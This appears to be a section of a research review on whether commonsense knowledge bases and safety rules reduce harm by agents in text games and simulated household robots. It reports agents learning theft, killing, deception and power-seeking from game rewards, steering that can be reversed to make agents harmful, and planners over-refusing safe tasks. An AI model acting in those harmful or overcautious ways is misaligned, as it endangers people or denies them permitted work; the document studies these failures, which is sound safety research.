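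The score of gpt-oss rose to 85.3% when it used only the statements that the judge rated highly. However, the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had seen the correct answers when it rated the statements, and a robot would not have a judge that already knew the answers.

The statements made both models much better at spotting contradictions and much worse at recognising when a sentence did not settle the matter. On these undecided cases, gpt-oss fell from 95.8% to 73.9% and Llama from 57.1% to 31.5%. A kitchen robot with the same tendency could take "pots are usually metal" as proof that a particular pot is metal, when it should check.

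## Experiments with agents in text games

Text games make it easy to test whether commonsense knowledge changes a program's actions as well as its answers. The program reads a description of a room, types a command such as "open the fridge", and reads the result. Researchers can count its mistakes and harmful actions. But the game names every object in words, which removes most of the problem of grounding.

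### Tidying a house with ConceptNet

*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextWorld Commonsense, a set of games in which an agent has to put household objects where they belong. For example, it scores a point for putting dirty underpants in the washing machine. The researchers took the objects and their places from vocabulary lists for people learning English, so the games would not favour ConceptNet in the way CommonsenseQA does. Only 12.2% of the correct pairs of object and place match a single ConceptNet triple, although in 66.1% the place is within three links of the object.

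The agent learns by trial and error, and at each step it uses ConceptNet as follows:

1. It picks out the noun phrases in the game's latest message and matches them to concepts in ConceptNet.
2. It adds these to the concepts it has already met in that game.
3. It retrieves the ConceptNet links between objects and possible containers, such as (apple, AtLocation, refrigerator).
4. A graph neural network turns the links into vectors, and the agent combines these with its representation of the text.
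5. It scores every action that the game allows and picks the one with the highest score.

Sometimes the agent would need to combine several links, such as those from a cap to a head, from the head to a hat, and from the hat to a hat rack. The first two links record only that the ideas are related, so the path hints that a cap belongs on a hat rack without giving a reason. Adjectives matter too, since clean wet underpants would belong in the drier.

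The table gives the average share of available points and the average number of steps, with a limit of 50 steps per game. Easy games have one object, medium games two or three, and hard games six or seven. The unfamiliar objects did not appear in training.

| Agent | Familiar, easy | Familiar, medium | Familiar, hard | Unfamiliar, easy | Unfamiliar, medium | Unfamiliar, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
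| Text only | 86%, 17.6 steps | 74%, 38.0 | 54%, 49.2 | 79%, 19.9 | 52%, 43.7 | 27%, 50.0 |
| With ConceptNet lookup | 89%, 14.2 | 78%, 34.7 | 51%, 48.5 | 83%, 19.1 | 56%, 41.0 | 28%, 50.0 |
| With facts people picked from ConceptNet | 92%, 13.7 | 88%, 29.3 | 54%, 46.4 | 89%, 16.9 | 71%, 40.0 | 26%, 50.0 |
| With Numberbatch vectors, no lookup | 96%, 11.8 | 85%, 27.1 | 57%, 44.2 | 81%, 19.8 | 80%, 34.5 | 29%, 50.0 |

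Automatic lookup added three or four points on the easy and medium games and made little difference on the hard ones. These gains are smaller than the typical variation between training runs. They are also about the same for familiar and unfamiliar objects, which is disappointing because facts should help most when the agent has not practiced with an object. Another text-only agent, which builds a graph of the game from its own observations, scored 87% on the easy games with unfamiliar objects, slightly better than the agent with lookup.

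Facts picked by people helped more, especially in the medium games with unfamiliar objects, where they raised the score from 52% to 71%. ConceptNet therefore held useful facts that the automatic search missed or buried among other facts. As in the question-answering experiments, retrieval seems to have been a large part of the problem.

Too many facts could also hurt performance. Murugesan and colleagues found that the agent did worse when given every link between the things it had seen than when given only the links between objects and containers. An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020), described agents "overwhelmed with too much commonsense knowledge".

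The agent in the last row of the table used ConceptNet only through Numberbatch, the word vectors that Speer and colleagues made from text and ConceptNet. It outscored the agent with lookup in five of the six columns. This weakens the case for lookup, although some of the advantage may come from the text used to make the vectors.

People who played the games needed close to the minimum number of steps, which is two for an easy game. The best agent needed nearly 12. These games test whether facts make an agent more efficient, but not whether they make it safer, because putting a cap in the wrong place harms nobody.

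### Labelling the harm in 25 adventure games

To study harm, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used older and nastier games in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* They adapted 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, including *Zork I*, and named the collection Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. A group of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant event.

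Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and trespassing is a 1. A failed attempt counts one level lower, with a minimum of 1. The player's reasons don't affect the label, so breaking into a house counts as bad even when it is justified.

This makes the labels consistent but crude. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the students 67% of the time about whether the event was good or bad, but only 24% about the whole label, including its target and seriousness.

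The games often reward bad behaviour. When Hendrycks and colleagues checked expert solutions to the games, they found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent that learns only from the score will learn some of those actions.

### How the penalty works

The basic agent in these experiments, called CALM, uses the small language model GPT-2 to suggest commands. A second network learns a Q-value for each command, which estimates how many points will eventually follow from it. Hendrycks and colleagues added a moral classifier, a language model trained on the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS, and used it to change the Q-values:

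Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the current situation, a is a possible action, and f(a) is the classifier's score for how immoral the action is. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set τ to 0.39 and the penalty γ to 10.

The agent then picks a command at random, using a softmax to set the probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each Q-value and divides each result by their total. Suppose the agent is in somebody else's kitchen and GPT-2 suggests three commands. The Q-values and classifier scores below are invented, but the penalty and threshold are real.

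| Command | Q-value | Classifier score | Q-value after penalty | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the silver spoon | 6 | 0.80 | −4 | 66.5% | 0.009% |
| open the window | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 24.5% | 73.1% |
| go west | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 9.0% | 26.9% |

Before the penalty, the agent steals the spoon about two times in three. Afterwards it does so about once in 11,000 choices, so the penalty effectively bans the theft. If the classifier had scored the theft at 0.38, there would have been no penalty and the agent would still have stolen the spoon about two times in three. The penalty also has no effect if the classifier flags all three commands, because subtracting 10 from every Q-value leaves the probabilities unchanged.

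This classifier would be a bigger problem in a household robot because it receives only the command, written as "I take the silver spoon." It has no information about who owns the spoon. Given "I turn on the microwave," it could not detect a cat inside.

### What the penalty achieved

The table shows the average harm to others per attempt at a game, weighted by how serious each act was, and the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

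| Agent | Harm | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's suggestions | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| CALM with the classifier's penalty | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| CALM with a penalty based on the true labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Expert human solution | 14.12 | 100% |

The penalty reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction.

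In the fourth row, the agent knew exactly which actions the students had labelled as immoral, and harm fell by 96%. The agent could therefore avoid penalised actions, and most of the harm that remained when it relied on the classifier came from the classifier failing to recognise bad actions. The classifier scored only 63.4% on a hard set of questions about everyday morality. The researchers had also set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless commands in the games.

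Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral action, which is closer to ordinary punishment. With the same classifier, this method left harm at 2.15. They note that one advantage of the method is that it can take an action's consequences into account.

The agent in TextWorld Commonsense retrieves statements from ConceptNet while it plays, whereas the moral classifier was trained on crowdworkers' judgements and has no stored rules to look up. The experiment with the classifier therefore supports collecting such judgements as training data, but none of these results show that looking up facts in a knowledge base prevents harm.

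### GALAD and the suggestions an agent never makes

Ammanabrolu and colleagues moved the moral judgement to an earlier stage. Their agent, GALAD, relies on Delphi, the model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and would have been too slow to run at every step, so they used it only to prepare the small language model that suggests commands.

That model learns from records of other text games, in which each example pairs a situation with the command the player gave. Delphi estimates the probability that the command was bad, and the training uses this loss:

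L = λ(1 − P(bad | c, a)) × L₀

L₀ is the ordinary loss for failing to predict the command, and λ is a constant. If Delphi assigns a 90% probability that a theft is bad, that example has a tenth of its normal influence on training. The finished model rarely suggests stealing, and Delphi is not used during the game.

The scores below include harm to the player and ignore how serious each act is, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

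| Agent | Harm | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| CALM with the ETHICS classifier's penalty | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same, with GALAD's extra game records | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with an added penalty during play | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with an added penalty on rewards | 1.53 | 2.45% |

GALAD did 15% less harm than the best earlier agent. The paper's headline figure of 25% is the reduction in harm per unit of progress. GALAD did 42% less harm than the agent in the third row, which is a fairer comparison in one respect because that agent learned from the same game records. Without Delphi's weighting, the extra records made the agent both better at the games and more harmful.

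Adding a penalty to GALAD made it slightly worse. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think an agent has difficulty pursuing points and avoiding penalties at the same time, and learns more easily if bad options seldom come up. They may be right, but this approach moves the norms even further from a form people can read. Crowdworkers wrote the norms down, Delphi learned from them, and another model learned some of Delphi's judgements.

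Every agent in the table averaged less than 4% of the points, so they hardly got beyond the scenes where they started. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which steered agents with a personality classifier, shows the same weakness in later, similar agents. In 10 of the 25 games, these agents failed to score in over 90% of attempts, whatever their personality.

### Reward against harm in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, introduced by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2023, avoids much of this difficulty by giving the player a list of choices. Its 134 games contain more than 572,000 scenes. Labels mark the choices that involve deception, theft, killing and other violations, as well as those that seek power or make other characters worse off.

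*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games. Harm scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points, as a share of the maximum | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a moral penalty | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
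| Trained for points, then steered at half strength | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Trained for points, then steered at full strength | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small language model | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical instruction | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

The agent that learned only to score points also became much more harmful than one acting at random. The third agent learned with the same kind of penalty as in Jiminy Cricket. Its score fell by two percentage points, and its violations fell by about a third.

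The two steered agents use the method that Mujtaba and colleagues propose. It leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its preferences with those of a classifier when it chooses:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

π(a) is the final probability of action a, and α is the strength of the steering. The researchers can change α at any time without retraining. Although they present their results as better than earlier methods, on these averages the older penalty looks like the better bargain. Steering at half strength removed only slightly more violations and cost nearly half of the agent's points. At full strength, the agent scored no better than chance.

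The averages slightly understate the effect of steering, because each agent was steered away from only one kind of harm. Full steering against killing reduced it from 162 to 50. But agents that avoided killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games offered those as the milder alternatives. Mujtaba and colleagues also showed that reversing the preference could make a well-behaved agent harmful again, so whoever controls the classifier can remove the protection as easily as apply it.

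The classifiers learned from MACHIAVELLI's own labels for other games in the collection, so the games they were tested on resembled their training data. An agent in a real home would have no such labels for the situations it met.

### Language models on the same games

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested current language models, such as GPT-5, on the 25 Jiminy Cricket games. The models had no knowledge base, moral classifier or special training on the games. The prompt told them to finish the game and didn't mention harm. The models could return to any earlier point in a game, and the study measured their progress by set milestones instead of points.

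GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through the average game. With the official hint booklets, it got 70% of the way and finished five of the games. These figures are based on milestones, so they can't be compared exactly with the older agents' results, but the improvement is clearly very large. The models had learned from text much of what these games require players to know about lamps, doors and ropes, so a knowledge base like ConceptNet has less to add.

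Their harm did not go away. Phan and colleagues let some of the models continue from 500 to 800 steps, without hints:

| Model | Progress at 500 steps | Harm at 500 steps | Progress at 800 steps | Harm at 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 | 41.2% | 26.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 | 35.7% | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 16.0 | 27.4% | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 | 25.4% | 39.8 |

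In the extra 300 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about two points of progress while its harm more than doubled. An agent that is stuck seems to keep doing damage, and Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same pattern in the much weaker agents of 2021. Over 500 steps, Grok 4 made slightly less progress than Claude Opus 4.1 but did 59% more harm, so harm doesn't depend only on how well an agent plays. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

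Some of the models' mistakes concerned the state of the game rather than general knowledge. In *Zork I*, they misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most of them struggled to climb back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up. A commonsense base would not contain either fact, because both depend on what the player has just done. A robot that forgot where it had put down a knife would need a reliable record of its own actions more than it would need more general knowledge about knives.

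## Experiments with household robot planners

Simulated homes are closer to real life than text games. A planner has to turn an order into physical actions, such as putting a pot in a microwave and switching it on, and researchers check whether those actions would hurt someone or damage something. A few teams have run such planners with and without a knowledge base, and their results are the most direct evidence available on whether stated common sense prevents everyday mistakes.

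### SafeAgentBench

Much of this evidence comes from SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks that Sheng Yin and colleagues published in 2024. The tasks cover ten kinds of hazard and take place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms where a program can pick up, open, slice, heat or break objects. Six hundred are detailed orders, half safe and half dangerous. Another 100 are dangerous tasks described more abstractly, and the last 50 are long tasks that a planner can complete either safely or unsafely.

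A planner has to handle both the safe and the dangerous orders well, because one that refused everything would cause no accidents but would be useless. Ordinary planners refuse too few dangerous orders. *SafeMind* (2025), which also proposes its own planner, tested five existing ones with GPT-4o as the underlying language model, and they refused between 9% and 37% of the detailed dangerous orders.

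### One plan, checked step by step

Wu and colleagues used kitchen tasks from this benchmark to test VIRF, the system behind the metal-pot example. VIRF combines a language model that writes plans with an ontology and a reasoning program that checks each plan before the robot moves. An ontology formally describes the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. This one also contains the safety rules, and a separate file describes the current scene.

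When someone asks for soup and the soup is in a metal pot, VIRF works like this:

1. The language model reads the order and the scene description. It proposes to pick up the pot, open the microwave, put the pot inside and switch the microwave on.
2. The checker makes a temporary copy of the scene description and updates it as if the robot had carried out the first action.
3. The reasoning program derives what follows from the updated copy and looks for anything that meets the definition of an unsafe state. It finds nothing, so the checker goes on to the next action.
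4. After the last action, the copy contains a microwave that is on and has a metal object inside. This meets the definition of unsafe microwave use, so the checker rejects the plan.
5. The checker fills in a report in plain English. The report gives the number of the failed step, the rule, the facts that triggered it, the objects involved and a possible correction. It also instructs the language model to abandon the task if no safe plan exists.
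6. The language model writes a new plan that pours the soup into a glass bowl, and the checker tests that plan in the same way.

The new plan as printed has no step for opening the microwave, so the example is presumably simplified. It still shows why the report includes the facts behind the rejection. If the model is told that the problem is a metal container in a running microwave, it can change the container and still heat the soup.

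The checker can also return "unknown". VIRF makes the open-world assumption, so it doesn't treat an unlabelled dish as metal-free, and it prompts the user to say what the dish is made of.

### Which rules reduced the hazards

Wu and colleagues ran VIRF and several simpler systems on 210 tasks in 28 simulated kitchens, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner. They mainly measured the hazardous action rate, the share of final plans that contain at least one unsafe action.

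| System | Hazardous action rate | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not refused | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planner | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Planner that reasons in steps | 9.8% | 59.1% | 35.4% | 14.4% |
| Planner with a second model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| Plain planner with all the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Planner that reasons in steps, with one report from the checker | 0% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
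| VIRF with machine-drafted rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| VIRF with hand-written rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| VIRF with rejections but no explanations | 0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| Full VIRF | 0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Putting the rules in the prompt removed more than 90% of the hazards. This is good evidence that stated knowledge can change what a planner does, even when nothing enforces the rules. It also leaves little for the formal checker to improve. If the rates cover all 210 tasks, the difference between 0.9% and 0% is about two plans. A system with a true hazard rate of 1.4% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no hazardous plans in 210 attempts.

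The explanations made VIRF more useful but no safer, since the hazardous action rate was already 0% when it rejected plans without explanation. Adding explanations cut the share of safe tasks the planner gave up on from a third to a fifth and raised the overall task completion rate by 14 percentage points.

A single report worked almost as well as the full loop. However, Wu and colleagues gave reports only for tasks the planner had already failed, including safe tasks it had wrongly refused. In a home, nobody would have marked the planner's refusals as right or wrong beforehand.

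VIRF avoided nearly all of the hazards when it used only the hand-written rules. It was hardly safer than the plain planner when its only rules were the 92 that a language model had drafted from safety documents.

Poor drafting doesn't seem to be the explanation. Three experts checked the 124 drafts over two days, spending about three and a half minutes on each, and accepted 63 without changes. The bigger problem is that the simulator can't test many of these rules. More than a quarter concern food safety or chemicals, but AI2-THOR has no raw meat, so a robot there can't spread bacteria from a chicken to a salad. Other documents covered keeping knives and hot liquids away from children, but the simulator has no children.

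Wu and colleagues therefore made three realistic images of hazards that the benchmark lacks. In one, bottles of ammonia and bleach stand beside a filthy sink, and the instruction is to scrub it with the available cleaners. Gemini planned to use both. VIRF refused the task because mixing them would produce toxic gas. That is much better than Gemini's plan, but a sensible adult would have cleaned the sink with just one of the two cleaners.

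Another image shows an adult guiding a toddler's hands as they cut vegetables, and the robot is told to tidy the kitchen. The rule treats any child near a sharp object as being in danger, so VIRF's expected response is to abandon the task and raise an alarm. Some parents might welcome the alarm, but others would be teaching their child to cook. The rule's lack of an exception for supervision is another example of the qualification problem.

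### How closely the hand-written rules fit the test

The hand-written rules accounted for most of the improvement, so it matters whether they would work in other kitchens. The published list suggests that the rules were fitted to the benchmark, although Wu and colleagues say they are general common sense.

Even the number of rules is unclear. The list's heading gives it as 30, but the list has 23, and the figures elsewhere in the paper are 13 hand-written rules and nine about actions. The first four on the list flag throwing, dropping, breaking or dirtying anything. Wu and colleagues attribute about 45% of the hazards in the kitchen tasks to simple single actions, mainly those four. A few lines of logic that ban these four actions could therefore catch a large part of what the benchmark tests.

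Many of the other rules are oddly specific. One concerns a tomato in a running coffee machine, another an egg in a cup, and a third filling a container with wine. Wu and colleagues describe the list as relying on abstract ideas such as hot objects, flammable surfaces and sharp objects, but none of the 23 rules uses these ideas, and 14 name a particular food, drink or kitchen item.

One rule makes it an error to slice something while holding a knife, because in AI2-THOR the slicing action fails if the robot is already holding the knife. In a real kitchen, this rule would stop a robot from slicing anything. Other rules flag any mug in a microwave and any kettle on a stove burner, though many people put them there. Rules this broad may explain why the system with only hand-written rules refused 23.7% of safe tasks, compared with 16.5% for the plain planner.

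The list also lacks a rule about animals in microwaves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that without one, VIRF would not detect the danger of putting a cat in a microwave. They expect that their method of drafting rules from documents would probably produce a rule covering all living organisms.

The researchers adjusted the test as well as the rules. They repaired orders that mentioned missing objects, added hints about where to find hidden ones, and changed safety labels they thought were wrong. For example, they labelled as unsafe every task that involved microwaving a whole potato or tomato with its skin on, because steam can make it burst. Fixing a faulty benchmark is reasonable, but people who know their own system's rules can easily choose labels that suit it, even if they don't mean to.

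The result still shows that a planner can follow written rules and that a checker can enforce them, but it doesn't show how often rules written for one set of kitchens would be enough in another. To find that out, one team would have to write the rules and a different team write the tasks without seeing the rules.

### What the 0% leaves out

VIRF returns a plan only if the plan passes its checker, and otherwise rejects the task. A hazardous plan can get through only if the rules or the scene description miss the hazard. In these tests, a person had corrected the scene description, making it less likely to miss a hazard, so the 0% mostly measures how well the rules matched the benchmark's hazards.

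When Wu and colleagues replaced Gemini with Qwen-72B, a weaker language model, and kept the same rules and checker, 1.3% of the final plans were hazardous. With the still smaller Qwen-7B, the rate was 0% because the system refused nearly every safe task and completed none. Comparing hazardous action rates therefore requires knowing how much work each robot completed.

Full VIRF also failed to refuse 12.1% of the inherently unsafe tasks. This is compatible with a hazardous action rate of 0% if its plans for those tasks left out the dangerous step. But the planner had accepted orders it should have refused, and only the later check prevented the robot from carrying them out.

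On a real robot, the scene description would have to come from cameras. VIRF's pipeline uses a vision model to find the objects, describe each one's material and state, and list their relative positions. In tests this took nearly three minutes per scene, long enough for the scene to change. The model's score of 76.3% measures only whether it named objects correctly. It could have scored 100% while mistaking metal for plastic, a distinction the microwave rule depends on.

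Wu and colleagues argue that the checker can compensate for poor perception. They gave it three faulty descriptions. One listed a plate as both plastic and metallic, another did not identify the contents of a spray bottle, and the third omitted the knife needed to slice a tomato. VIRF avoided a hazardous plan in all three cases. But each of these faults appears in the description as a contradiction or a gap. If the camera system labels a metal bowl as plastic with high confidence, the description contains neither, and the reasoning program will validly infer from the false label that the plan is safe.

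The corrected scene description also makes it harder to compare VIRF with the ordinary planners, which did not receive it. The description can't explain the whole improvement, since the version with machine-drafted rules presumably had it too and still produced hazards 11.0% of the time. But it may explain some of the small gap between VIRF and the planner with the rules in its prompt.

In their ethics statement, Wu and colleagues describe VIRF as a way to reduce risk rather than eliminate it, and warn that the word "verifiable" may give people a false sense of security. This cautious description fits the evidence better than their claim of proven safety guarantees.

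### Plain-language rules in SafeMind

A formal checker needs formal rules and a formal description of the scene. *SafeMind* avoids both by storing its rules as ordinary sentences, each with a cause and a consequence. One rule is not to put electronic devices near water, because they can short-circuit.

The study's benchmark, SafeMindBench, has 5,558 samples that combine an order with an image. They test four kinds of problem:

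- The order itself is dangerous, such as pouring hot water near a dog.
- The order is harmless but the scene is not, such as switching on a microwave with a cat inside.
- The order lists steps in a dangerous sequence or leaves the sequence open, so a robot might heat an empty pot before filling it.
- The order states a limit that the robot must respect, such as pouring the oil no more than two steps after turning on the stove.

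Language models wrote the tasks, an image generator drew the scenes and people checked them. GPT-4 then judged each planner's list of actions against the expected behaviour. No robot carried out the actions, even in a simulator.

SafeMind's own planner, SafeMindAgent, adds three checks to an ordinary planner based on GPT-4o. Before planning, it turns the order into a vector and retrieves the three stored rules whose vectors are closest. A smaller model discards irrelevant ones, and the planner reads the rest. After planning, it pairs each step with each thing it has observed and searches the rules again. In the cat example, one pair would be "turn on the microwave" and the cat inside it, which would make a useful rule much easier to find than the order alone would. The last check compares the finished list of actions with the rules and the order, and sends faulty plans back.

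The table shows the safety rate, the share of cases in which the planner broke no safety requirement. ReAct was the best of the five existing planners. The averages for the three partial versions are this report's calculations from the published scores, weighted by the number of tasks, as the study's own averages are.

| Planner | Dangerous order | Dangerous scene | Dangerous sequence | Stated limit | Average |
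|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.8% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 82.0% | 47.4% |
| SafeMindAgent without checks | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% | 77.6% | 41.0% |
| with rules retrieved before planning | 42.4% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 77.8% | 57.6% |
| with rules retrieved after planning too | 56.9% | 72.6% | 76.4% | 78.5% | 68.0% |
| with the final check too | 58.1% | 72.8% | 78.5% | 92.5% | 71.9% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a knowledge base because there the system only finds rules and passes them on, without deciding whether anything is safe. That alone raised the average by nearly 17 points. Performance on stated limits hardly changed, which is what one would expect if the rules caused the gain, since they don't cover deadlines. The full system completed 93.8% of safe tasks, about the same as the best existing planner, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

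In dangerous scenes, such as the one with the cat in the microwave, the system has to avoid harm and still finish the job. The full system avoided harm in 72.8% of these cases and did both in 59.8%. Without the checks, it did both in 34.0%.

The rules had a considerable advantage, however. The researchers had a language model turn each of 300 SafeMindBench tasks into a general rule, then tested the planner only on the remaining tasks. But the same process had generated all the tasks, repeatedly using finished tasks as models for new ones. A rule taken from one task about a hairdryer and a bath is therefore likely to help with several others about electricity and water.

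A further experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers kept the planner the same and gave it 300 rules from different kinds of task:

| Source of the 300 rules | Dangerous order | Dangerous scene | Dangerous sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 58.6% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| Dangerous scenes | 41.0% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| Dangerous sequences | 32.4% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| An equal mixture | 56.2% | 76.6% | 77.6% |

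The planner handled 32.4% of dangerous orders safely with rules about sequences, compared with 58.6% with rules from dangerous orders. Both sets had the same number of rules, so the difference comes from what the rules covered. Rules from dangerous orders did carry over to dangerous scenes, where they worked almost as well as rules from the scenes themselves, presumably because the orders and scenes involve the same hazards, such as heat and electricity.

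The mixture did better on sequence tasks than 300 rules about sequences, although only about 100 of its rules came from those tasks. A varied base of modest size may therefore be better than a large one about a single subject. The results are single figures without error ranges, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

Retrieval also produced some lucky successes. In one case, the planner was told to put a heavy vase on a table where a cat was lying. It didn't identify the danger to the cat, but it retrieved a rule about placing heavy objects so that they don't fall, which led it to revise where to put the vase. The cat was safe, but the rule had nothing to do with animals, and a light but scalding cup of tea might not have triggered it.

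On SafeAgentBench, SafeMindAgent refused 73.3% of the detailed dangerous orders, about twice the rate of the next-best planner. This is useful supporting evidence because the tasks come from another team, but it isn't fully independent, since SafeMind's researchers had drawn some of their original seed tasks from existing benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench. On the long tasks, unsafe completions fell only from 6% with ReAct to 4% with SafeMindAgent, a difference of one task in 50.

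The full system did not always follow a rule even when the order itself stated it. It respected 98.0% of limits on sequence but only 84.0% of those on timing. The researchers suspect that language models make mistakes when they count steps. The same problem would affect a stored rule such as "turn off the stove within two steps", however well the system retrieved it.

### ConceptNet on a robot arm

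VIRF and SafeMindAgent both use small knowledge bases made for safety. ConceptNet is much larger and wasn't built for safety, so a robot using it needs a way to find the relevant parts.

In 2018, Leilani Gilpin, a computer scientist then at MIT, had used ConceptNet in reasonableness monitors, which check the output of another part of a machine against common sense and explain the result. For example, if a car's vision system reported a mailbox crossing the road, a monitor could flag this as unreasonable because mailboxes don't move by themselves. This is a sensible way to catch faulty perception, but like the critic that filtered ATOMIC-10x, a monitor could rule out a real but unlikely hazard, such as the cat in the microwave.

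*ConceptBot* uses ConceptNet to learn about the objects in front of a robot arm. It chooses which triples to keep as follows:

1. A vision program names the objects on the table.
2. For each object, the system fetches up to 100 links from ConceptNet and considers seven relations, including IsA, MadeOf, HasProperty, UsedFor and RelatedTo.
3. It turns each link into a vector and compares it with the vectors for seven properties: fragile, hold liquid, dangerous, safe, deformable, stable and poisonous.
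4. It keeps the links whose similarity to one of these is above 0.75.
5. A language model reads the remaining links and decides which properties each object has. For tasks that involve risk, it also rates from 1 to 5 how dangerous each object is, alone and in combination with others. In one example, a plastic cup scores 1 by itself and 3 with a microwave.

A similar search finds links that help interpret the user's request. If ConceptNet has too little information about an object, the system searches Wikipedia.

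The researchers chose the threshold by trying a few values. About 35 links remained at 0.70, about 20 at 0.75, and only about three at 0.80. The link between the jack bean, a poisonous plant, and "toxic" scored 0.79, so a threshold of 0.80 would have removed it. That link uses the relation RelatedTo, which doesn't specify whether jack beans are toxic or, say, a remedy for something toxic, so the language model has to infer that they are toxic.

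To choose an action, the system asks the language model five times what to do next and multiplies two scores:

S(a) = S_LLM(a) × S_affordance(a)

S_LLM(a) is the share of the five replies that name action a. S_affordance(a) is lower if the object's location is uncertain, if the object barely fits in the gripper, or if it is fragile or dangerous. Danger therefore lowers an action's score without ruling the action out, so the system could correctly detect a hazard and still go ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the five replies name an aluminium tray for the microwave and one names a ceramic dish, and that the penalty halves the tray's score. The tray scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the dish scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the robot microwaves the tray.

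*ConceptBot* reports tests of its planner against SayCan, an earlier one from Google. Both planners multiply a language model's score for an action by an estimate of whether the robot can do it, and both used GPT-4o-mini in the tests.

| Task type | SayCan | ConceptBot without ConceptNet | Full ConceptBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with an implied goal | 31% | 64% | 87% |
| Tasks involving risk | 15% | 58% | 76% |
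| Sorting by material | 20% | 51% | 70% |
| Separating toxic items | 36% | 56% | 86% |

On tasks involving risk, the full ConceptBot system succeeded 76% of the time and SayCan 15%. Without ConceptNet, ConceptBot still succeeded 58% of the time, so ConceptNet accounts for 18 of the 61 percentage points between the two systems. The rest comes from other improvements, such as making the model consider each object's properties before it plans.

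An 18-point gain would still be substantial if it held up, but the test has only eight tasks involving risk, each repeated ten times. Repeating a task shows how consistent the planner is, but it doesn't add new hazards. The gain is equivalent to about one and a half of the eight tasks, so one unusual task could change the result a great deal.

The larger gain on toxic items, 30 points, also comes from a favourable test. For the toxicity and material tasks, the researchers chose objects that ConceptNet covers so that they could measure its benefit. This fairly tests whether the robot can use a fact in the knowledge base, but not how often the base would have that fact.

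One of the planner's errors clearly violated the last of the five conditions, obedience. Someone asked it to put items made only of paper into a bin. It correctly worked out that transfer paper also contains plastic and wax, but put the transfer paper in the bin anyway. The researchers explain that the part of the system that interprets requests sometimes gives more weight to what the user seems to want than to the properties it has been given. In a kitchen, the same tendency could lead the planner to record that a tray is metal and still heat it.

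On 600 detailed tasks from SafeAgentBench, ConceptBot scored 80%, compared with 46% for the next-best planner. The score is the harmonic mean of success on safe tasks, s, and refusal of dangerous ones, r:

H = 2sr / (s + r)

This formula lowers the score of a planner that does well on only one of the two. For a score of 80%, s and r must each be at least 67%, even if the other is 100%. ConceptBot could therefore have accepted up to a third of the dangerous orders. The 80% is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much ConceptNet contributed.

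### Planners without a knowledge base

Language models have improved quickly, and a planner may no longer need to be given the fact that metal sparks in a microwave. In CAPSafe, a benchmark from October 2026, several models recognised more than 90% of unsafe actions without a knowledge base. Yet the best one completed only 78.19% of long tasks safely.

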